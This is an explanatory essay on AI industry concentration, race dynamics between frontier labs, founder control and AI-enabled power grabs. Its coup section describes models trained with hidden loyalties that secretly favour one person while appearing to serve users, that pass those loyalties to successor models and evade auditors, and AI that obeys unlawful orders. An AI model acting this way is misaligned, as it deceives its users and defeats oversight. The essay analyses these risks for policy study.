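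AI received almost two-thirds of venture funding in the third quarter, with some going to newer companies as well as famous ones, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). In the United States, AI's share was higher, at 82.7% of deal value for the first nine months of the year (Dominguez, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, 2026). AI's large share does not prove that the leading companies are safe from competition, because some of the money funds their challengers.

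Venture capital figures also leave out the biggest sources of capital. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its stock market listing in November, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Google and Meta can spend their own profits. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest data centre owners would invest $770 billion in 2026, more than all the venture capital that KPMG counted worldwide in the first nine months of the year.

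### Why no company has won yet

The lead among frontier AI models changed hands repeatedly in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in late October on another index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Three weeks later, the firm ranked Google's next model third, behind Fable and Astra. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the frontier "a two-horse race", though it may be too early to rule out Google.

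The lead in revenue has not been secure either. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $13 billion in August 2025, while Anthropic's had reached only $9 billion by that December. Anthropic then caught up, even though OpenAI had a famous product and hundreds of millions of users. This suggests that user data and habit are not enough to lock in a winner.

Anthropic's position may be equally fragile. Its annual sales rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, but its revenue grew by 45% in the third, which would still be very fast for almost any other company. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and the appeal of OpenAI's Astra.

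Competition is also bringing prices down. Artificial Analysis found that Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, was about as good a coding agent as Fable 5.2 and cost roughly half as much per task. A developer may therefore have only a few months to earn back what it spent on a model before a cheaper one matches it.

Software can make switching even easier. Quirke and colleagues propose a system in which "judge" programs score many models on qualities such as accuracy and legal knowledge, and a "router" uses the scores to choose a model for each question. The router might send simple arithmetic to a cheap model and a contract dispute to a legal specialist. Most of the researchers work for Martian, a company that develops routing software, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. A popular router could also become a new bottleneck, because its owner would decide which models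 got customers.

#### Open-weight models

Open-weight models weaken concentration in a different way. Any company with suitable hardware can run one without paying for its training, so F in the cost formula falls to almost zero for everyone except the original developer. These models are also close to the leaders in quality. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 they had trailed the best closed models by about four months, a gap comparable to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

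In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which were cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called the trend a security risk and wanted to bar these models from federal contract work. If Congress also restricted their use by private companies, it would remove some of the strongest price competition that American developers face.

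Someone still has to pay to train open-weight models. The best ones come from a few developers, mostly Chinese, and any of them could stop releasing its newest models. Companies could keep using models they had already downloaded, but those would fall further behind newer ones each month.

#### Would automated research make a lead grow?

All this evidence comes from a period in which people still directed most AI research. If AI takes over much more of that work, as Anthropic plans, a small lead could widen.

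If frontier progress sped up, even a constant delay would matter more. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months and 8 points on Epoch's index, which implies that the frontier advances about 2 points a month. If automated research doubled that pace and open-weight developers stayed four months behind, the gap would grow to 16 points, and customers would notice a much bigger difference between open-weight and frontier models.

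The delay itself could grow, though this is harder to predict. A leading company could keep its best model private and use it only for research. Rivals would then have nothing to study or copy, and public rankings would not show the company's lead. Parekh writes that insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI already fear what their unreleased models can do.

Automated researchers still need chips for their experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. A company with the best automated researchers but only a quarter as many chips as its rivals combined would soon have more ideas than it could test. Its rivals would also be automating their research, and several are only weeks or months behind the leader.

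The evidence through 2026 therefore suggests that a small group of leading companies is more likely than a single winner. It is weaker evidence about 2028, because nobody has yet seen several companies compete when most of their research is automated.

#### One winner or a group of three to five

A single winner could raise prices, cut off customers or set conditions for governments, which would have no other supplier. With three to five companies, a government can switch suppliers, as the Pentagon did. Customers get lower prices, and employees who object to one company's conduct can join another.

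But a small group can still act together where its members' interests coincide. Four or five companies can often avoid a price war without an illegal agreement, because each knows that the others will match a price cut. They can also oppose the same law, as OpenAI, Google and Meta did with SB 1047. Shared investors and suppliers give them more interests in common. Competition between them also keeps up the pressure to release models quickly, which can make each company less careful.

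Breaking up or restraining a dominant firm would address the dangers of a single winner, but it would do little about a stable group of firms that compete for customers while agreeing on politics.

### How founders keep control

Market share shows which companies are powerful, but not who makes their decisions. Ordinary shares carry one vote each, so founders usually lose control as they sell shares to raise money. Many technology companies let their founders keep control by giving them shares with extra votes.

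A founder who owns 10% of a company can outvote the public shareholders who own the other 90% if the founder's shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one. For every 100 shares, the founder has 100 votes and the public has 90. Under this arrangement, a founder needs just over 9% of the shares for a majority. Mark Zuckerberg controls over half of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares. Elon Musk also has extra votes at SpaceX, and the Google co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half of the votes at Google's parent company.

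Anthropic separates its co-founders' voting power from their wealth. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders hold a special share through a jointly owned company, and that share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no claim on profits. Lichtenberg points out that each co-founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still have a say in how the special share is voted.

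The founders' power has limits. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the number of founders in the joint company has been below three for 90 days. Mowshowitz still concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees support them. Seven founders who might disagree are a better check than one person, but outside shareholders cannot remove them.

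Founders have a reasonable defence of such power. A chief executive whom shareholders can dismiss may find it hard to delay a profitable model for safety reasons. Investors in founder-controlled companies also seem to do well. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This share structure may not have caused the difference, because founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand it. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares.

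A nonprofit controls OpenAI, so no founder has a majority of the votes. OpenAI was still privately owned in late November 2026, and private companies publish much less about their finances than public ones. For weeks, outsiders were wrong about its annual revenue by $20 billion. Listing its shares would make OpenAI disclose more, but it wouldn't necessarily give investors a deciding vote, since Anthropic published hundreds of pages for investors without giving them one.

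Founders who cannot be outvoted also have political influence beyond their personal donations. They can decide which laws their company supports, whether it refuses a government contract, and how much it gives to advocacy groups.

### Wealth as the lasting risk

In a July 2026 *Guardian* essay, *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that this concentration of wealth and power is the greatest danger from AI. They sympathise with people who oppose data centres but think the protests miss the larger problem. In their view, AI companies can lose many local disputes and still pursue the much larger goal of capturing the value that whole industries such as software, law and medicine now create.

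Leading AI companies win some local disputes over data centres. In Saline Township, Michigan, local officials voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the town of 3,000 people and forced a settlement that let them build. Schneier and Sanders observe that opponents do best against early, speculative proposals and worst against well-financed ones, so local resistance may hurt small developers more than the leading companies.

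Data centres might prove a temporary concern. As smaller models improve, people may run them on their own phones and computers, and demand for huge data centres could collapse as demand for fibre-optic cable did in the early 2000s. Schneier and Sanders expect the owners' wealth and political influence to remain a problem whatever happens to the data centres.

They are also sceptical of the fight between the AI super PACs, because they consider Anthropic and OpenAI "fundamentally on the same side politically". In their view, the two companies back opposing positions on safety because both profit from the idea that controlling their products is the world's most important challenge. Their argument goes too far on safety rules, where the two super PAC networks support candidates and laws that differ in ways that would matter to any developer. It is more convincing on economic questions, because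 the networks are fighting over safety and preemption, not over whether to tax AI computing or limit the fortunes of the companies' owners.

If cheap models on people's own devices replaced the data centres, the leading AI companies would lose customers, and their founders could lose much of their wealth, because most of it is in shares. Anthropic would still owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computing it no longer needed. But elections cost so little compared with these fortunes that even a crash in share prices might not end the founders' influence. An Anthropic co-founder's $20 billion stake could lose 90% of its value and still be worth eleven times what all AI donors together had given before the 2026 midterms.

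## How the prize for coming first affects safety

Fortunes this large give AI companies a reason to hurry. A company that delays a model for extra testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Much of the harm from an accident would also fall on people outside the company, so companies have less reason than society to prevent accidents.

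### Two companies and one prize

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth $100 billion, and each can be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is fast, it wins nine times out of ten. Each fast company adds 10 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that would leave both with nothing. The table gives one company's expected winnings.

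| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | $50 billion | $9 billion |
| Company is fast | $81 billion | $40 billion |

A company that hurries while its rival is careful has a 90% chance of winning the $100 billion prize and a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, so it expects $81 billion (90% × 90% × $100 billion). Each company expects more from hurrying, whatever its rival does. Both therefore hurry and expect $40 billion each, although they would expect $50 billion each if both were careful.

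Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) writes that one arises when cutting corners is the better choice whatever the others do, and everyone is worse off when they all do it. Both conditions would still hold here if AI were much more dangerous. Being fast remains the better choice until each fast company adds about 44 percentage points to the risk.

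Reducing the advantage of speed has a stronger effect. If a lone fast company won 55% of the time instead of 90%, it would expect $49.5 billion, slightly less than the $50 billion it could expect by being careful. Being careful would also pay slightly better when the rival is fast ($40.5 billion compared with $40 billion), so the dilemma would disappear.

The companies in this example consider only their own winnings. When both hurry, everyone else faces a 20% risk of catastrophe and gets no share of the prize.

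### Rivals, hostility and information

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, published as a report in 2013 and in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as ability minus safety, wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

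Hostility, written e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, it doesn't care who succeeds. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, the risk of disaster with n teams is

1 − µ / (e × n)

or zero if this is negative. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win. A team's carelessness only causes a disaster if that team wins, so a likely loser risks little by cutting corners.

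The next table uses the model's formulas with µ = 1, so the full range of ability counts as much in the race as the full range of safety.

| What the teams know | Two teams, full hostility | Five teams, full hostility | Two teams, half hostility | Five teams, half hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

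Knowing how capable rivals are increases the risk, because a team that knows its rival is close will cut corners to stay ahead. When all teams know each other's abilities and are fully hostile to one another, the leader's safety level equals its lead. A lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% risk of disaster. A much larger lead would let the leader take full precautions, but large leads are rare when many teams compete.

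Adding teams to the race does not always increase the risk. If ability matters far more for winning than cutting corners on safety, and each team knows only its own ability, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

The AI companies of 2026 are closer to the more dangerous rows than to the first, because they test their own models constantly and can see public rankings of their rivals' models. But the theoretical model behind these rows assumes that the winner takes everything and that each team chooses its safety level only once.

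### Gan's model of the race

The economist Li Gan built a more detailed model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). It follows three equal companies through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

#### Computing power and danger

Each company divides its computing power between serving customers, research on more capable models and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Progress accelerates as AI improves, so the second half of the progress takes only about three months. Cutting the share for capabilities research from 50% to 25% delays the end of the takeoff by only about four months, because computing power doubles every six months and a slower company therefore has more of it at each stage.

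The hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, and Gan takes the catastrophe to be a loss of control over AI. It depends on the danger of having the current model in use (h), the danger of each step towards a stronger one (k), the speed of progress, and accumulated safety knowledge (S):

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e<sup>−S</sup>

A year of safety research at the full-speed rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would otherwise be. Slowing down from full speed gives the companies more time to learn before they reach dangerous levels of capability, but it also keeps them at each level for longer. With Gan's numbers, the net effect is to reduce the total danger.

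#### The contest and the hazard externality

Half of the industry's value is a prize for commercial leadership, and a company that arrives early is more likely to win it. A one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against each rival by about 2.5. If its two rivals are level with each other, the lead raises its chance of winning from about 33% to 55%.

A company will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the hazard enough. The reduction it demands is

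r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly cost of waiting for profits, N is the number of companies, κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

- The first term, 0.25% a month, is the ordinary cost of earning profits later.
- The second, 0.5%, comes from the hazard externality, the part of the risk created by one developer's speed that falls on others. A catastrophe would destroy all three companies' profits, but each counts only its own loss. It therefore demands three times the reduction in hazard to make up for the same wait.
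- The third, 7.5%, comes from the contest, because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals.

The total is about 8.3% a month. The benefit of a rule that applies to all three competitors has to exceed only the first 0.25%, because the rule delays them equally and so doesn't change anyone's chance of winning the prize. That benefit also includes any reduction in losses for all three, not just one.

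| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that allows at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

#### What the numbers assume

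These results describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, then chose κ so that racing companies would spend 50% of their computing power on research. The model therefore cannot show that real companies race this hard, only how strongly the prize would have to depend on speed if they did.

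The conclusions depend on how decisive the contest is assumed to be. If it were half as decisive, the racing companies' risk would fall from 75% to 49%. The lead among frontier models has changed often in 2026, which suggests that arriving a few weeks early has decided little so far.

If Gan instead assumes a 25% risk at full speed, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The contest then explains 44% of the difference on average, compared with 65% in the main scenario. AI researchers have put the risk at 5% to 10% in surveys, although those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff. If the risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the companies race as fast as Gan assumed.

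The common rule with no deadline would also nearly halt capability research for almost six years, which a government seems unlikely to impose. The version limited to 12 months is more realistic but leaves a 47% risk. Neither is necessarily best for society, because the model counts only the companies' profits. It would favour going slower if it included everyone else's losses from a catastrophe, and faster if it included the medicines and other benefits that going slower would delay.

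### One company's restraint and the White House accord

If one of Gan's three companies alone cut its research share to the level in the common rule, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. They would slow a little because each would have a better chance of winning, and so more to lose in a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, because each could gain by speeding up again.

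The White House accord of September 2026 does not limit speed, so in Gan's model each company has as much to gain from hurrying as before. The accord's audits could still reduce the risk if they made companies do more safety research. Raising every company's safety share from 5% to 25% would lower the risk from 75% to 54%, even though the companies would respond by racing faster. With the same safety share and a common rule, the risk would be 4.1%.

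A fall to 54% is slightly better than one company could achieve by almost stopping its capability research, so the accord would be valuable if it had this effect. But the accord sets no minimum for safety research, and Gan's model does not measure how well audits work. Even if Congress made the accord's checks compulsory, every company could still go as fast as it liked.

### When companies slow down on their own

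In Gan's model, companies choose one speed at the start and keep to it, so they cannot respond if a rival breaks a promise. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies change speed at any time and watch each other's progress. It assumes that safety research advances at a steady rate and that a catastrophe is possible only while the leading AI model is ahead of that research.

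When the danger is low, both companies race. When the danger is high enough, only mutual restraint is stable. In between, either can last, so the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. Under mutual restraint, two companies that are level with each other advance as fast as safety research does, and pause if they are slightly ahead of it. If one company pulls ahead of the other, the other races to catch up, which makes cheating less profitable.

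Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, because companies that limit their growth to its pace give up less. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that can hide its best model until release may build a large lead before its rival reacts.

Two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examined a harsher version in which a company that stops can never restart. It opens with a conversation at Davos in January 2026, in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei agreed, but warned that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

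If each company in this version can see at once that the other has stopped, both stop before the technology passes a specific level. Both may race until a disaster happens if they find out too slowly, or if each thinks its rival is likely to be reckless and never stop. Better monitoring can backfire when trust is moderate, because each company may wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

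Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it mostly helps. The two models concern different kinds of information: learning that a rival is close behind encourages a company to cut corners, but a company can pause more safely if it knows its rival has paused. An inspector could in principle confirm a pause without revealing how capable a company's best model is.

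#### Rival countries

A pact among American companies would leave out China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that American haste could provoke the race the United States fears.

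*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can each race, at an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. Two nearly equal countries both race if they fear losing to each other more than they fear losing control of AI. As their fear of losing control grows, each becomes willing to pause if the other does, and eventually prefers to pause whatever the other does. If one country is well ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

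Two members of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, co-wrote the paper. Its model nevertheless shows a real weakness in the claim that stopping is never in a country's interest. The claim assumes that losing the race is worse than losing control of the technology, an assumption few governments would state openly.

### People and language models in a race game

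Researchers have tested a simplified version of the AI race, though no experiment can reproduce competition for trillions of dollars. In each round, two players choose between safe development, which moves them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moves them one and a half steps and earns more points immediately. The race ends at a random moment after at least five rounds, and the leader wins 100 points. The winner may then lose everything in a setback. The chance of this rises with the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

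*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people often played unsafe even when the maximum risk of a setback was 90%. This is less reckless than it sounds, because one unsafe round in a nine-round race is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe, and it carries only a 10% chance of a setback. Players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead. If AI companies behave similarly, a safety rule that covers only the leaders could miss the developers most tempted to take risks.

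In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time on average. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for one of Google's Gemini models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 played unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. People varied widely, while each model tended to repeat a few patterns.

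These percentages are weak evidence of how safe the models are. In a separate test of a small Qwen model, Pham and colleagues found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Its play could also change when they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with letters. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, as people did, but the pattern reversed when they told it to play a risk-loving executive. The human results are better evidence about competition, though the players had far less at stake than an AI company does.

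### When a company should want a common rule

The race models suggest when an AI company would profit from lobbying for a common rule. Leaving aside the cost of delay, it gains if

q<sub>rule</sub> × (1 − P<sub>rule</sub>) > q<sub>race</sub> × (1 − P<sub>race</sub>)

where q is its chance of winning the prize and P is the probability of catastrophe, each with the rule or with a race.

In the earlier example, two companies compete for $100 billion, with a 20% risk if they race and none under the rule. If the companies are equal, each gains $10 billion from the rule. If one company is ahead and would win the race 70% of the time, it expects $56 billion from racing. It should therefore support a rule that preserves its lead, under which it expects $70 billion, and oppose one that makes the companies equal, under which it expects $50 billion. Its rival expects $24 billion from racing and would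 gain from either rule.

Whether the leader should oppose a rule also depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is. If it puts the risk at 2%, racing is worth $68.6 billion to it, and it should oppose any rule that would cut its chance of winning below about 69%. Either company should also oppose a rule if it expects competitors to evade it or foreign competitors to fall outside it.

This fits the pattern of AI donations fairly well. Andreessen and Horowitz, who consider the danger exaggerated and invest in many young companies, have paid to oppose strict rules. Anthropic, which considers the danger large and is among the leaders, has paid to support them. But the formula doesn't show whether donors act out of greed or conviction, because a company's view of the danger affects both what it thinks is right and what it expects to earn.

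A company's public support for a common rule is weak evidence that it wants the rule. If it expects the rule to fail, it can support it without giving anything up, and doing so may improve its reputation. Paying to elect legislators who would pass the rule is stronger evidence.

### The call to pace the frontier

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on the whole AI industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that efforts to prevent harm needed time to catch up.

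In the first of the plan's three steps, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, work inside the company. The other two steps were only requests to the rest of the industry, as the blogger Vonk (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Hassabis and Elon Musk also supported slowing down, and more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown.

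Giving evaluators access to the companies addresses the problem of secrecy in Fudenberg and Koh's model only if rivals learn enough from the evaluators to trust each other. It does not directly slow any company down, and Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November.

Neither company broke a promise by continuing, since neither had committed to slow down alone. The companies Gan describes would also prefer a slower race, but each keeps going until a rule binds its rivals too. A company that wanted credit for caution without slowing down would have reason to act the same way.

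Anthropic had a self-interested reason to want a slowdown. It was level with OpenAI or slightly ahead in capability, so a rule that kept the companies in their current order would have protected its position. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies' profits. That is a fair objection to such a rule, but Anthropic would also have given up the chance to pull further ahead.

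The companies' political activity was less consistent than their statements. Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, and Anthropic circulated a draft bill that Hashim judged weak. If the two companies want a common rule, they should lobby for the SAFE AI Act's power to limit how quickly models become more capable.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown pact

Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The Sherman Act is the main US law against agreements that restrain competition. The consumers want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

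The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had begun working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead, but they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

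The companies released more capable models that autumn, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove that a slowdown harmed them. The Sherman Act also requires an agreement, and does not forbid a company to slow down because it sees a rival doing so, which is how restraint works in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But once the companies hold private talks about safety, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they agreed to slow down or are only responding to what they see each other do.

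A real pact might hurt customers in some ways but not others. Under Gan's common rule, companies would use about 95% of their computing power to serve customers, up from 45%, but customers would wait years for better models. Gan thinks antitrust law should distinguish limits on research speed from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. That suspicion is reasonable, because executives who meet to discuss how fast to develop models could easily move on to when to release them and what to charge.

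Asking Congress for a limit is a legally safer way for companies to slow down together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that competitors may campaign jointly for a law even if it would restrict competition. Antitrust law therefore gives companies that sincerely want a common rule another reason to spend money on politics.

### Fewer racers, more power

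In Gan's model, companies race harder as their number grows. The risk of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five, when they put all the computing power they can into research. A single company would go as slowly as the common rule requires, because both extra terms in the formula disappear when the number of companies, N, is 1.

The increase depends partly on how Gan counts the danger. If each new company adds its own hazard instead of sharing a fixed total, the total risk rises with the number of companies in the cases Gan tested, even though each company may do less research. Gan also cites a 2026 paper in which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources from safety towards speed.

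Breaking up a dominant AI company could therefore make a catastrophe more likely. Letting the leading companies merge could make the race safer but leave the remaining companies with more power over customers and governments. The models support only the safety side of this trade-off, because none includes a company that uses its power to weaken the rules or avoid oversight. A monopolist that goes slowly in Gan's model might still be careless in practice, because no rival would expose its mistakes.

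In Gan's model, there are two ways to slow the race without reducing the number of companies. One is for every company to publish its research findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and the risk would fall as far as it would under a common rule. In practice, companies delay publication or keep their best work private, and foreign rivals would see the findings too.

A common rule is more practical. If every company must keep to the same research share, the risk in the model no longer depends on the number of companies, so a government could allow five competitors and still have a slow race. To enforce the rule, officials would have to inspect data centres and decide how fast some of the country's most valuable companies could improve their products. The owners of those companies would have even more reason to influence the choice of officials.

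## How a few companies could gain unaccountable power

Donors who want weaker AI rules still depend on other people. Voters must elect their candidates, legislators must pass the changes and officials must carry them out, and any of them can refuse. Power concentration means that a small group makes major decisions without effective checks from others. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could cause this by letting the group act without the people whose agreement it now needs.

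### Why powerful people need others

States depend on their citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence keeps governments roughly in line with what people want, perhaps more than elections do. States that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. A government that can live on oil revenue needs less from its citizens and can more easily ignore them.

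Large projects need many people's cooperation, whether a government or a company runs them. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, which Rose Hadshar wrote for the career advice group 80,000 Hours. People in such organisations can quit, strike or tell a journalist what is going on.

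Suppose an illegal plan needs n people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99<sup>n</sup>. That is 90% for ten people, 37% for a hundred and 0.004% for a thousand. A leader who could replace most of the thousand with obedient AI systems would be much less likely to be exposed.

People don't really decide independently, especially soldiers. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher Tom Davidson described Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side. So each bases his choice on what he expects the others to do, like the legislators in the earlier example who would defy a rich fund only if enough colleagues did. A check that depends on people refusing together can fail suddenly. But people who seize power still need cooperation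 afterwards. In Ghana, one military government became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

AI workers could weaken or strengthen this check. Copies of one model all have the same training, so they act more like one person than like many. If the model will help with an illegal plan, probably every copy will. If it is trained to refuse, the plan loses all its AI workers at once. Much therefore depends on who decides what the model will refuse to do.

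### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar work at Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They think the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and senior officers are the most likely to misuse it, and they identify three risk factors.

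#### AI loyal to institutional leaders

A soldier or civil servant can refuse an unlawful order, but an AI system that replaced them might obey one leader without question. People could choose such a system without planning a coup. A company might want an AI system doing engineering work to follow every legal instruction because ethical limits would make it less productive. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders, and designers in a hurry might never decide what the robots should do when an order is illegal.

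Davidson regards American soldiers' loyalty to the Constitution as a strong check on any president, but he told AXRP that under current law it might be legal to program robots that replace them simply to obey the commander-in-chief. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over whether the supplier or the military decides what an AI model will refuse to do raised a milder version of the same problem.

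#### Hidden loyalties

Someone who controlled a model's training might train it to secretly favour one person while appearing to serve its users. By 2025 researchers had built simple models that concealed their aims, but Forethought judged that giving a prominent model a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing would be very difficult. This could become easier if AI systems did most of the development work with few people watching. A secretly loyal model might also pass its loyalty on to the models it helped to build.

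Detection methods should also improve, so nobody knows which side will have the advantage. Outside auditors would be at a disadvantage if a company's models were far better than theirs, or if the company did not let them examine its training data.

#### Exclusive access

A small group could also gain power by having AI abilities that nobody else has. This could happen if one company pulled far ahead of its rivals, or if a government merged the companies into one project. It could happen within a company too. Many employees now use the newest models before the public does, but executives might restrict that access for security reasons while keeping their own. Once AI did most of the research, executives would need fewer researchers, who are the people best placed to notice abuse.

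Rival companies are an important protection because, if several have similar models, none has exclusive access. In the autumn of 2026, the lead changed hands within weeks. Forethought agrees that a single leading project would be much more dangerous. But competition does not stop a chief executive from gaining an advantage over employees and regulators, and rivals can't respond to a model they have never heard of. They also check each other least where their interests coincide, as their interests did over California's SB 1047.

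The coup scenarios are conjecture. They depend on AI far more capable than the models of 2025, and two of the three risk factors also require governments or armies to replace people with it. Replacing an army's soldiers would take years and be hard to hide. Exclusive access is the more immediate concern because it can arise inside one company before any government has bought the technology.

### Losing influence without a coup

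Hadshar's later work gives more weight to slower changes. A few people could become rich enough to bypass existing institutions, or the public could lose the ability to understand what was happening and organise against it. Either change would also make a deliberate seizure of power easier.

AI would make wealth matter more because money could buy work without the need to recruit people. Hadshar told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that a billionaire who wants a lot done today must find people with the right skills, persuade them to do it and organise them, which gets harder the more people are involved. With capable AI, the billionaire could buy more computing power instead.

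In the future Hadshar describes, the United States still holds elections, but parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Most people have no job, so they vote for whoever offers the most generous benefits. A small group decides foreign policy and what the country invests in, but most people are getting richer and do not object.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar decline but are less sure that anyone would end up in charge. Companies and governments that kept people in control would lose out to competitors that left more decisions to AI, until even the owners had little say. Kulveit and colleagues call the result relative disempowerment if people remain prosperous but lose influence over the economy and the state, and absolute disempowerment if people can no longer secure even food, land or basic freedoms.

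#### How far it has gone

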